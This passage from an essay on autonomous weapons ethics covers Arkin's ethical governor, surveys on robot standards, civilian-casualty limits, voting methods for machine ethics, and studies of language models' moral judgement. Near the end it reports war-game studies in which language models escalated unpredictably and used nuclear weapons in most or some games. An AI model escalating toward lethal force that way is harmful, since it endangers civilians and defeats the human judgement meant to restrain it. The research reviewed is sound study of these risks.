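Other inputs also contain value judgements. The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt about a target is too much, so somebody has to choose τ. If the robot's certainty is accurate, setting τ at 0.9 means accepting that up to one in ten of the targets that only just pass will be wrong. The carnage formula adds up civilian and friendly casualties, so whoever writes it has to decide how many civilians count as much as one soldier, a question on which Kasher and Yadlin disagree with Margalit and Walzer. Arkin and colleagues also consider letting a human commander, but never the machine, override the laws of war in an imminent catastrophe, and somebody would then have to decide what counts as one.

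People can at least inspect these choices. A human officer also has some limit for a target like the convoy, but she may not know what it is, and nobody can inspect it before she takes off.

### What standard people want robots to meet

As part of the same project, Moshkina and Arkin (2007) surveyed people online about armed robots, reporting the results in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. They used answers from 430 people, of whom 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some belonging to more than one group. They counted the other 116 as the general public. One question was whether robots should meet higher or lower ethical standards than soldiers, or the same ones.

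| Group | Higher | The same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| Robotics researchers | 67% | 32% | 2% |
| Military | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Policymakers | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| General public | 70% | 28% | 2% |

It isn't clear what people meant by "higher". Some may have wanted stricter rules for robots, such as a ban on attacks that would kill any civilians. Others may have wanted robots to follow the soldiers' rules more reliably than soldiers do. A weapon that met Arkin's goal would satisfy only the second group.

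People held robots to high standards but were still not comfortable with them. Averaged over several kinds of operation, 68% accepted a human soldier taking life within the laws of war, but only 33% accepted an autonomous robot doing so. About two thirds saw risk to civilians as a significant concern, while 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit. Since 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start, some may have expected robots to behave better in each battle but do more harm overall.

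The participants were volunteers who had heard about the survey through robotics newsletters, press articles, internet forums and Arkin's own talks, so the percentages don't represent any wider population. The researchers emailed 268 state politicians, and only 13 responded. In a companion paper on the roboticists, Moshkina and Arkin report that 93% had a positive attitude towards robots, which makes their doubts about armed robots more striking than the public's. The survey is almost twenty years old, and people who have since watched drones fight in wars might answer differently.

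### Better than which soldier?

"Better than human soldiers" could mean better than the average soldier, better than one who always tries to obey the law, or better than the best. The difference matters because a minority may commit most of the misconduct. Suppose ten soldiers in a company of 100 mistreat three civilians each and the other ninety mistreat nobody, an average of 0.3 civilians per soldier. Replacing all 100 with robots that mistreated an average of 0.2 civilians each would reduce the total from 30 to 20. The robots would be better than the average soldier but worse than ninety of the soldiers they replaced. The army could protect more civilians by removing only the ten who mistreat them.

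A robot's calmness gives it no advantage over a soldier who never knowingly breaks the law. She still makes honest mistakes, but to outperform her, the robot would have to recognise targets or estimate harm more accurately. For air strikes, this is often the more important comparison, since most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentified targets rather than cruelty, according to the American military's own instruction. Arkin and colleagues admitted that accurate identification was beyond the technology of the time in most situations, but believed that machines could eventually outperform people. Image recognition has improved greatly, but a camera that can recognise a rifle still can't tell whether its owner is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, also stresses the role of context in applying the rules, and doubts that an "ethical robot"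 design would make up for a robot's limited ability to tell targets apart.

Requiring a robot to match the best soldier seems too strict. If an army rejected a robot that would kill fewer civilians than its actual troops, some civilians would die because the robot was held to a standard those troops don't meet. The fairest baseline is probably whatever the army would otherwise do, including other uses of the same technology. For example, a governor that only blocks attacks could be installed in a piloted aircraft, so that a strike went ahead only if the pilot ordered it and the governor didn't block it. This would prevent many strikes made in anger while keeping a person who might notice what the governor missed. Arkin's argument would then have to show that removing the pilot makes civilians even safer.

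*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that reliability can't be a fixed property of the weapon either. Some missiles home in on the strongest radio signal and can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter, so they are dependable over an enemy air base but endanger civilians over a city. The article therefore proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use older ones. On this view, a robot that outperforms soldiers in a laboratory test might still do worse than them when a badly trained unit uses it.

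Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of attacks. If robots halved the civilian deaths per attack but their speed led an army to attack three times as often, these deaths would rise by half.

### One setting for a hundred commanders

Even if robots eliminated all misconduct, Adams and Baker would still disagree, because their disagreement doesn't come from anger or fatigue. An army that replaced both with a machine would have to choose a limit. The advantage of a single limit is that two similar families living beside two similar targets would get the same protection. If any limit from 30 to 200 is permissible, choosing one removes an arbitrary difference and wrongs nobody. But if there is a correct limit and the army chooses the wrong one, every machine will repeat the mistake.

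Suppose 100 commanders each consider a separate attack that would kill 100 civilians, and that this toll is excessive. Each commander has a 20% chance of setting the limit on civilian deaths too high and attacking. If they err independently, we expect 100 × 0.2 = 20 wrongful attacks, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. The chance of more than 30 wrongful attacks is about 0.6%.

Now suppose 100 machines share one setting, which also has a 20% chance of being too high. There is an 80% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 20% chance of 100. The expected number is still 20, but the standard deviation is 40.

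Real commanders fall between these cases because they share doctrine, training and orders. If the correlation between any two commanders' mistakes is *r*, the standard deviation is √(16 × (1 + 99*r*)).

| How the mistakes are related | Expected wrongful attacks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (*r* = 0) | 20 | 4 |
| Slightly correlated (*r* = 0.1) | 20 | 13 |
| One shared setting (*r* = 1) | 20 | 40 |

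Even a slight correlation more than triples the spread. The Israeli officers who could risk 20 civilian deaths per strike from October 2023 already shared a setting to some extent. But each of them could still refuse a strike, and the last row doesn't include that option.

The expected harm is the same in all three cases, so the choice depends largely on how quickly people would find and correct a mistake. Once the army finds that a shared setting is wrong, it can change all 100 machines at once, whereas retraining 100 commanders takes months. If reviewers always caught a bad setting after ten attacks, the expected number of wrongful attacks would fall from 20 to 2 (0.2 × 10).

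This would be a strong argument for machines if reviewers could see the mistake, as when software confuses ambulances with troop carriers. A limit that is too high is much harder to detect, because the attacks go as planned. Disagreement between commanders is one of the few warnings available. If 80 of them refuse an attack that 20 would order, somebody is likely to ask why. Machines with a shared setting would all produce the same decision, and people might take that agreement as evidence that the decision was right.

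An enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. If every drone holds fire near a cemetery, enemy soldiers have good reason to meet in cemeteries. The army would then have to relax the rule, and mourners would lose some of their protection.

### Whether rules can replace judgement

A deeper objection is that no setting could be right, because moral judgement doesn't reduce to rules. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defend this view in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Their first argument is that moral judgement isn't codifiable, meaning that we can't state moral principles in full as rules that someone could follow without further judgement. They say it takes abilities such as moral imagination or seeing a fact as morally important, which they think robots can't have even in principle.

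A programmer could add a rule to hold fire if the taxi is taking someone to the hospital. But the driver may be a fighter using a patient as cover, or the patient may already be dead. Each exception needs further exceptions, and the programmer has to think of them all in advance. A good officer can recognise that a detail matters even if nobody has mentioned it to her.

Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, is more cautious in *LAWS and the Law*. He agrees that if autonomous weapons reduced avoidable harm, this would be a very good moral reason to adopt them, but he thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law. Computer commands are completely concrete, like an instruction to rinse your plate and put it in the dishwasher if the dishwasher is empty. A principle like "Treat people with respect" is so abstract that it applies in countless situations without describing any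 of them. Laws usually fall in between, and they include permissions as well as prohibitions. Soldiers move between these kinds of rule without noticing, but a programmer has to make each distinction explicit. Schieman considers this research problem difficult but not impossible.

One reply to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is that armies already regulate killing through rules, such as casualty thresholds and rules of engagement. This reply works well for prohibitions such as the one on attacking hospitals, but less well for proportionality, where the treaty uses the word "excessive" and the commander has to judge what counts as excessive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think a machine can't supply that judgement.

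Arkin's better reply is that his argument doesn't need complete rules. If a governor gets 5% of cases wrong because its rules are crude, and soldiers get 10% wrong because they are afraid, the governor protects more people. The objection still matters because the governor would fail mostly in unusual situations that its makers didn't foresee, and tests of ordinary situations wouldn't reveal those failures. The objection has less force against systems trained on human judgements, because their makers don't have to write the rules down.

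### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. They imagine a racist who joins the army when his country is fighting a just war against people he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. There seems to be something wrong with his killing, and with an army that knowingly sends him to do it. The right reasons for killing an enemy soldier might include defending innocent people. A machine can't act for that reason or any other, so its decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, however good the results.

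The comparison is not entirely fair, because the racist disturbs us mainly by having a vile reason, and a machine has no reasons at all. A cruise missile doesn't act for the right reasons either, but we judge the person who launched it by hers. One could answer that the missile goes where she sends it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the person who dies, so that choice isn't made for her reasons. That answer seems right if she releases the weapon over a whole province for a week, but weak if she sends it against a single convoy that she has identified herself.

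Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's two arguments also seem to count against driverless cars. A car may have to choose between hitting a cyclist and endangering its passenger. It has no moral imagination, and if it swerves, it doesn't do so out of concern for the cyclist. Yet if driverless cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, most of us would want them on the road.

A driverless car is built to transport people and rarely has to choose who gets hurt, whereas a weapon that selects targets makes such choices as part of its function. Killing an enemy soldier is also what the weapon is meant to do, while a death caused by a car means something has gone wrong. These differences may justify a stricter attitude to killing combatants, but they are less convincing for the civilians in the taxi, whom nobody is trying to kill. They would presumably prefer the weapon that is less likely to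 hit them, even if it doesn't act for the right reasons. So the lack of right reasons probably matters, but not enough to outweigh a large and well-established reduction in civilian deaths.

Acting for reasons also has practical value. Schieman points out that soldiers who break the law of war nearly always understand what it requires. Someone who understands why civilians deserve protection can notice when a rule no longer protects them, as an officer might if her orders listed a building as a barracks but she saw children's clothes drying on the roof.

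### Scoring a weapon's legal and ethical readiness

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system. In an interview with Weng on the website Robohub, Arkin said he believed the same framework could work for service robots, such as personal care robots.

More recent work concentrates on testing. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, presents a method of scoring autonomous weapons. They developed it with engineers from the arms company Lockheed Martin, with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. The method starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divides this into five principles for responsible artificial intelligence. It then divides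 each principle into smaller claims, until a test can provide evidence for each one.

The testers would run many simulated variations of a mission. The final scores would depend on how ethically difficult the mission is, what the weapon's design should enable it to do, and how it behaves in the simulations. For each of the five principles, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the legal minimum. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters show abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for actively reducing civilian harm.

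This replaces Arkin's original baseline, which required the weapon to be better than soldiers. The weapon now only has to meet the law's requirements, as defined by a military lawyer. The change avoids the question of which soldiers to compare it with, but it could allow a weapon that meets the legal minimum and still does worse than a careful officer. Arkin and colleagues describe the method but report no test results, so we don't yet know whether a high score in simulation would predict good behaviour in war.

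The worked example is again the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi. The simulations could show how often a weapon drops the bomb and how many people in the taxi die, but the lawyer has to decide whether those deaths are excessive. The Israeli legal experts in the 2016 experiment often disagreed about whether the same strike was proportionate. If two military lawyers disagreed about the taxi, one could give the weapon a 0 and the other a 1 for the same behaviour.

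## Can a machine learn its standard from human judgements?

Designers could collect thousands of people's verdicts on attacks like the taxi case, rather than rely on one lawyer's, and train a machine to combine them. They would not have to write the standard down. Researchers first tried this on a large scale with driverless cars, and language models now learn from human judgements less explicitly.

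### A vote among 1.3 million people

In June 2016, researchers at MIT opened a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose who should die. For example, the car could hit a wall and kill its three passengers, including a young girl, or swerve and kill a man and his dog who were crossing on a red light. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The participants were volunteers who could play repeatedly, so they did not represent their countries. Only 130 of the countries supplied 100 or more responses, according to MIT News.

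The project began as a study of what people prefer. Several of its researchers then helped to turn the data into a way of making decisions, which Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, describe in four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.
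2. Learn a model of each person's preferences, which gives a weight to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their age.
3. Combine these models into one by averaging the weights.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how the voters would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The model allows voters to be inconsistent. Each outcome *x* has a typical score *μₓ*, but how much a voter likes it varies around that score from one occasion to the next. The probability that a voter prefers *x* to *y* is Φ(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the typical score of *x* is one point higher than that of *y*, the voter chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

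Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in such a model, the option with the highest typical score wins, or at least ties, under all the common voting rules. Designers don't have to choose between, say, counting first preferences and the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. But the rules agree because the third step has already merged everyone into one typical voter. If half of the voters think like Adams and half like Baker, the combined model describes someone in between, who may not exist.

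Averaging weights can also produce a surprising standard. In the first calculation for Clark, the headquarters was worth 60 points, and each civilian death subtracted 0.3 points on Adams's view and 2 on Baker's. The average weight is 1.15, which gives a limit of about 52 deaths (60 ÷ 1.15). Averaging their limits of 200 and 30 deaths gives 115. Averaging the weights would therefore forbid an attack expected to kill 100 civilians, while averaging the limits would allow it.

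Averaging may also give a minority less than its proportional share of wins in disputed cases, even if everyone answers honestly, as *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds for a population with two groups. Suppose, for example, that each case has two features and that each group's weights on them are drawn as an arrow, with both arrows the same length. If the arrows are at right angles and the minority makes up 30% of voters, the average arrow points about 23° away from the majority's. The minority then wins about 26% of disputes (23 ÷ 90), provided that cases are spread evenly in all directions. Its share shrinks as the groups' disagreement grows, falling to about 13% when the arrows are 150° apart.

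### A Moral Machine for weapons

Ilse Verdiesen, who studied at Delft with the support of the Dutch army, proposed a version of the website for autonomous weapons. In her master's thesis, Verdiesen (2017), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, describes a drone that protects a military convoy. Users would see two scenarios and choose the more morally acceptable one. The scenarios could vary in six ways:

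- a person or the weapon itself controls the drone;
- the convoy is in a desert or a village;
- the bystanders are men, women or children;
- there are between one and five of them;
- the attack harms them or it doesn't;
- the drone only defends the convoy against direct threats, or also attacks vehicles on a target list.

This makes 240 possible scenarios. Users would judge them in pairs that differ in only one respect, so that researchers could tell what caused a preference. This restriction leaves 1,200 possible pairs. Users would then see how their answers compared with other people's and could judge the scenarios again.

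Verdiesen wanted to begin with a password-protected experiment and open it to the public later. Visitors to the original website could design their own dilemmas, but she advised against allowing this in the weapons experiment because people might create scenarios that targeted Muslims or women. She also thought Western views dominated the debate and hoped that data from many countries would broaden it.

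She wanted to inform research and public debate, and did not propose that the votes should control a weapon. They would be poorly suited to that, because only one feature changes at a time, so users never have to choose between protecting the convoy and sparing two children. Researchers would learn that people prefer one death to five, but could only guess from the consistency of the answers how many deaths people would accept for a given military advantage. The second round might also increase agreement without improving judgement, since some people would move towards the majority.

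### Whether popular preference is moral correctness

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to the whole approach because it uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. A machine tested this way scores well if it reproduces the survey's average answers, but the score only measures how closely its decisions match popular opinion. Philosophers invent dilemmas to explore conflicts between principles, so the dilemmas have no agreed answers against which to mark a machine.

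Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that taking a machine's moral standard directly from human judgements derives an "ought" from an "is". The fact that most people would spare the passengers doesn't imply that a car ought to spare them. The argument needs another premise, such as "machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe". They reject that premise because people often cheat, and whole societies have accepted slavery.

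A designer can remove prejudices from the data, but the machine's standard then depends partly on the designer's own moral standard. Kim and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine's creators made an ethical choice when they left race out of the scenarios. Verdiesen made a similar choice when she ruled out scenarios designed by users.

Designers could let only experts vote. Kim and colleagues discuss a system that learns from the intuitions of professional ethicists, but object that we can't check whether experts judge better than other people unless we already have valid principles to test their judgements against. The same objection applies to treating the officers in the headquarters experiment as experts, and those officers also disagreed with each other.

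How often people choose one option over another may not show how much more they value it. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a kidney donation study that used the choices of 289 people to derive the value of matching different patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable. Similarly, if 90% of officers would rather risk an adult's life than a child's, they may all think that the child counts for only slightly more.

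The best defence of voting is that it can cancel out individual mistakes, which assumes that there is a right answer. Suppose an attack is either excessive or not, and each of 99 officers has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. If they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because they share a bias, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes a shared bias worse.

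Noothigattu and colleagues say that their system makes credible decisions where no agreed principles exist, not that it finds moral truth. They would use its voting method only after technical and legal constraints had failed to settle the matter. This defence is reasonable for a car, which has to do something when its brakes fail. But a weapon can usually hold fire, and proportionality is itself a legal constraint, so a vote about it would decide what the law allows. Many of the people who vote on driverless cars will also share the roads with them, whereas the residents beside an enemy headquarters are unlikely to have a vote.

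### One limit from 99 officers

If an army accepts these objections but still wants to base a weapon's limit on its officers' judgements, it has to combine numbers that differ enormously. Statman and colleagues give the following figures for people who named a limit for the attack on the headquarters.

| Group | Median limit | Mean limit | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 50 | 11,448 | 229 |
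| Academics | 125 | 2,027 | 16 |
| Laypeople | 47.5 | 53,393 | 1,124 |

If the weapon used the officers' mean instead of their median, its limit would be 229 times as high. As with the air base, one extreme answer could explain most of this difference. If one officer wrote a million, leaving that answer out would reduce the mean to about 1,360. That would still be 27 times the median, so a few other answers would also have to be very high.

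At least half of the officers who named a limit would forbid an attack expected to kill 100 civilians, because they put the limit at 50 or lower. At least half of the academics who named one would allow it, because they put the limit at 125 or higher. A weapon that used the median limit would therefore attack if it had learned from the academics but not if it had learned from the officers. If it used the mean, it would attack in both cases, even though most of the officers it had learned from would forbid it.

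The median seems the better choice. It can include people who answered "no civilian deaths" or "almost any cost", because we only need to know that their limits lie at the bottom or the top of the range. With the mean, someone has to turn "almost any cost" into a number, and that number may determine the result.

The median is also harder to manipulate than the mean. Suppose five officers want limits of 10, 30, 50, 100 and 200. The median is 50 and the mean is 78. If the officer who wants 200 writes 810 instead, the mean rises to 200, the limit she wanted, while the median stays at 50. She can change the median only by writing a number below 50, which would move it further from the limit she wants.

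This works if preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each officer has an ideal limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. The median ideal limit then can't lose a majority vote against any other limit. If the median is 50 and someone proposes 80, every officer whose ideal is 50 or lower votes against 80, and they make up at least half of the group.

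Some preferences don't have this shape. Suppose three officers are choosing among the original attack on the headquarters, a smaller bomb that achieves half as much, and holding fire. The first prefers the original attack, then the smaller bomb, then holding fire. The second prefers the smaller bomb, then holding fire, then the original attack. The third would rather hold fire, but thinks that if civilians have to die, the attack should at least destroy the headquarters, so he ranks the smaller bomb last. In pairwise votes, the original attack beats the smaller bomb, the smaller bomb beats holding fire, and holding fire beats the original attack, each by two to one, so whatever the weapon did, a majority would prefer something else.

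The median can also be unstable when a group splits into two camps. If 50 officers want a limit of 200 and 49 want 30, the median is 200, but it falls to 30 if one officer switches from 200 to 30. An army should therefore look at the whole distribution before it uses the median, and be especially careful if there is a gap in the middle.

### A majority for an attack that most officers reject

Voting can go wrong even when every question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose three officers vote on whether the headquarters is a lawful target and whether, assuming it is, the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. All three agree that the attack is permissible only if both answers are yes.

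| Officer | Is the target lawful? | Is the harm acceptable? | Is the attack permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three officers answer yes to each question, but only one would permit the attack. A weapon that learned from the first two columns would attack, while one that learned from the last column would hold fire. Each officer's reasoning is logical, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because a different pair of officers says yes to each question.

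Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can always avoid such inconsistencies if it accepts any consistent set of views, counts all voters equally and treats every question the same way.

The problem applies to designs like Arkin's governor, which check several conditions separately. If designers set each condition by majority vote, the weapon could carry out attacks that most voters would forbid. The 2016 experiment with Israeli legal experts suggests this could happen in practice, since the experts were much more likely to call the targeted killing proportionate than to answer yes to all four legal questions.

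Designers could avoid the inconsistency by asking only whether the attack is permissible. But then the weapon wouldn't learn why the second and third officers refused. If new intelligence proved that the building was a military headquarters, the third officer would change his mind and the second would not, and a weapon trained only on their verdicts couldn't predict this. It would be safer to ask all three questions and let the weapon attack only if a majority answers yes to each.

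### How wording and images change a language model's answer

Developers train language models without holding an explicit vote, but they still have to combine human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when the people comparing answers want different things, the standard method implicitly combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that the developers may not have chosen deliberately.

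The judgements of a model trained on human judgements can depend on how a question is worded. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, while people did not. Such a model could answer "no" both to "Should the drone fire?" and to "Should the drone hold fire?" The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

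Context matters too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 language models on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers changed the descriptions in up to three ways. They stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life; they described the victims' suffering vividly; or they replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a relative. They gave each version to each model 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options so that neither would distort the results.

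In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The changes made most models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break it. Models that followed the rule more strictly at first shifted about as much as the others, so a test using only the original dilemmas would not show how easily context could influence a model.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Replacing a stranger with someone close raised people's support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, vivid suffering raised it by 10.5, and stating the benefit raised it by 8.3. Most models, by contrast, responded most to the stated benefit. GPT-4o mini agreed best with people on the original dilemmas, but matched them on only 13 of the 20.

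Sensitivity to context is sometimes reasonable. People who agree with Kasher and Yadlin, for example, think it matters whose civilians are in danger. But Sauter and Schirmer tried to keep the consequences the same, so a model that changes its answer when someone merely spells out the benefit is a poor judge of proportionality. An officer's briefing will probably explain why the target matters, and that alone could change the decision.

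A weapon would also have to judge from images. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models that process both text and images. In one experiment, the models had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with ratios of lives saved to lives lost ranging from 1:10 to 10:1. The researchers presented the dilemmas as text, as the model's own description of an image, or as the image itself, which also contained the text.

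When the dilemmas were presented as text, Llama 3.2 90B had a 10% probability of acting if ten people would die to save one, and a 60% probability if one would die to save ten. With images, the probability stayed between 30% and 35% regardless of how many would die or be saved. LLaVA 1.6 34B rarely acted with text but nearly always acted with images. The models could read the words in the images almost perfectly, and their answers from written descriptions were mostly close to their answers from text, so the image itself seems to have caused the change.

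With images, Llama barely responds to the number of lives, so it would fail a test like the sensitivity test the officers passed. The pictures looked like scenes from a simple computer game, and none of the six models was among the most capable when the paper appeared, so the results may not apply to newer models or real drone footage. But the results do show that testing a model on written cases is not enough if it will work from a camera. Making the weapon describe the scene in words first might help, but if the description left out a child, the weapon would not take that child into account when deciding.

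### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play the role of national leaders in games. These games test decisions about escalation, not proportionality, but they show how models behave when their choices affect what happens next.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action, from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

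That study had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how more than a hundred national security experts and several versions of GPT responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly in particular actions and in how aggressive they were. Telling the models to simulate players who were all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

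Benjamin Jensen and colleagues compared seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend more escalation to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China and Russia. An army that chose one of these models for its speed or price would also be choosing how readily it recommends escalation, perhaps without knowing it.

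In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model gave in completely to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit, but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

We shouldn't read these percentages as predictions of a real war. Nobody dies in the game, and a model may treat it as a contest to win, as human players sometimes do. Payne's games also had no human players, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The effect of the deadline is more informative, because it comes from comparing the same model with and without a deadline. An army that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have underestimated its aggression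 under a deadline.

### Whether models keep human disagreement

The experiments suggest that models narrow the spread of human judgements and add variation of their own. A model that learned from Adams, Baker and thousands of other officers might therefore not reproduce the spread of their judgements.

Sauter and Schirmer chose dilemmas that are meant to be ambiguous, yet newer models from most developers almost always followed the rule. An earlier study of the same kind of dilemma had found models much less certain. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the pacifists and sociopaths that models simulated also behaved too much alike.

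Ordinary training can cause this narrowing. Suppose 60% of officers would refuse an attack, and developers reward a model for matching the answer of an officer picked at random. If the model always refuses, it matches 60% of the time. If it refuses 60% of the time and attacks 40% of the time, it matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The reward therefore favours always giving the majority's answer, and the minority's answer disappears from the model's behaviour. That might be acceptable if the majority is right, but a user who only sees refusals could easily mistake a 60–40 split for a consensus.

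Models' answers also vary for reasons that have little to do with human disagreement. Officers may disagree about 100 deaths because they value lives differently, whereas a model may change its answer because someone reversed the question or showed it a picture. Averaging over several wordings can reduce this variation, but it can't restore the officers' disagreement once training has removed it.

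To find out how much of each a model has, researchers could give it the headquarters case many times in several wordings and compare its limits with the officers' 25th and 75th percentiles of 30 and 200. They would also have to check why its limits varied. A model whose limits ranged from 30 to 200 because of changes in punctuation would match the officers' figures without representing any officer's view.

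### Training for several views at once

Some researchers want models to preserve moral disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever view its user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in a given population do.

Presenting the range of judgements would suit a model that advises a commander. It could show that most officers who named a limit would refuse an attack expected to kill 100 civilians, that at least a quarter would allow it, and why they disagree. The commander would learn that her view isn't the only defensible one. But a weapon must either attack or hold fire, so presenting the range doesn't give it a standard.

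A model that adopts a specified view could follow Adams's standard in one war and Baker's in another. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its sensitivity to context, and could make the model more or less sensitive by strengthening or weakening the pattern. A developer might use this technique to reduce the influence of vivid descriptions. But someone still has to decide which view the weapon should adopt and which kinds of context should matter.

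Matching the population's proportions would be disturbing in a weapon. Between a quarter and a half of the officers who named a limit would allow 100 deaths, so the weapon would attack in that share of identical cases with that many deaths. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* discusses a similar method, which picks one voter at random and follows that person's view. This gives minorities a proportional share of decisions, but a random draw could spare one family and kill another in the same situation.

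Another option is to keep a separate model of each officer's views and attack only if enough of them would approve. The designer then has to decide how many are enough. With the officers who named a limit for the headquarters, the choice would have these effects:

| Share of officers who must approve | Highest number of expected deaths |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 200 |
| Half | 50 |
| Three quarters | 30 |

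Requiring three quarters of the officers to judge an attack permissible protects civilians better and gives some weight to the possibility that the stricter officers are right. It also stops some attacks that most officers consider permissible, so a country fighting off an invasion might lose more of its own people. The officers' answers can't settle which share to require. An army could ask the officers to vote on that too, but it would first have to decide how large a majority that vote would need.

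## Can the choice of standard be left to law, commanders or procedure?

Requiring a certain share of officers to approve an attack still builds one answer into the weapon. Designers who prefer not to build one in could program only the rules that nobody disputes, let commanders set the rest, or focus on how carefully people prepare an attack instead of how many civilians it may kill.

### Building in only what people agree on

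Hardly anyone in these debates defends aiming at civilians, so a ban on it is the obvious first rule. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A draft from these talks, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would prohibit directing autonomous weapons' attacks at civilians or civilian objects. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution from the same month, affirms that existing international law applies to these weapons.

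A machine can't follow the ban on attacking civilians until somebody has decided who counts as a civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether a driver who brings ammunition to the front counts as one, but a weapon that detects him has to treat him as either a civilian or a target. Somebody also has to decide how likely it must be that a person is a target before the weapon attacks.

Designers could add whatever experts agree on about proportionality. In their closing remarks in the Hebrew report by Statman and colleagues, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman write that experts' answers converge only in extreme cases, where the harm is very small or very large relative to the target's value. They think the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when choosing the word "excessive". A weapon built on this agreement would attack when nearly all experts would permit it, hold fire when nearly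 all would forbid it, and refer all other cases to a person.

Suppose that "nearly everyone" means three quarters of the officers who named a limit for the enemy headquarters. The weapon could then attack by itself if expected civilian deaths were no more than 30, hold fire if they were above 200, and refer anything in between to a person. The range referred to a person would be wider if designers required nine tenths of the officers to agree, or if they counted the officers who would accept no deaths or almost any number. These figures apply only to attacks on a country's general staff. Designers would need new figures for a brigade's staff or a bridge, and until they had them, the weapon would have to refer almost every attack that endangered civilians to a person.

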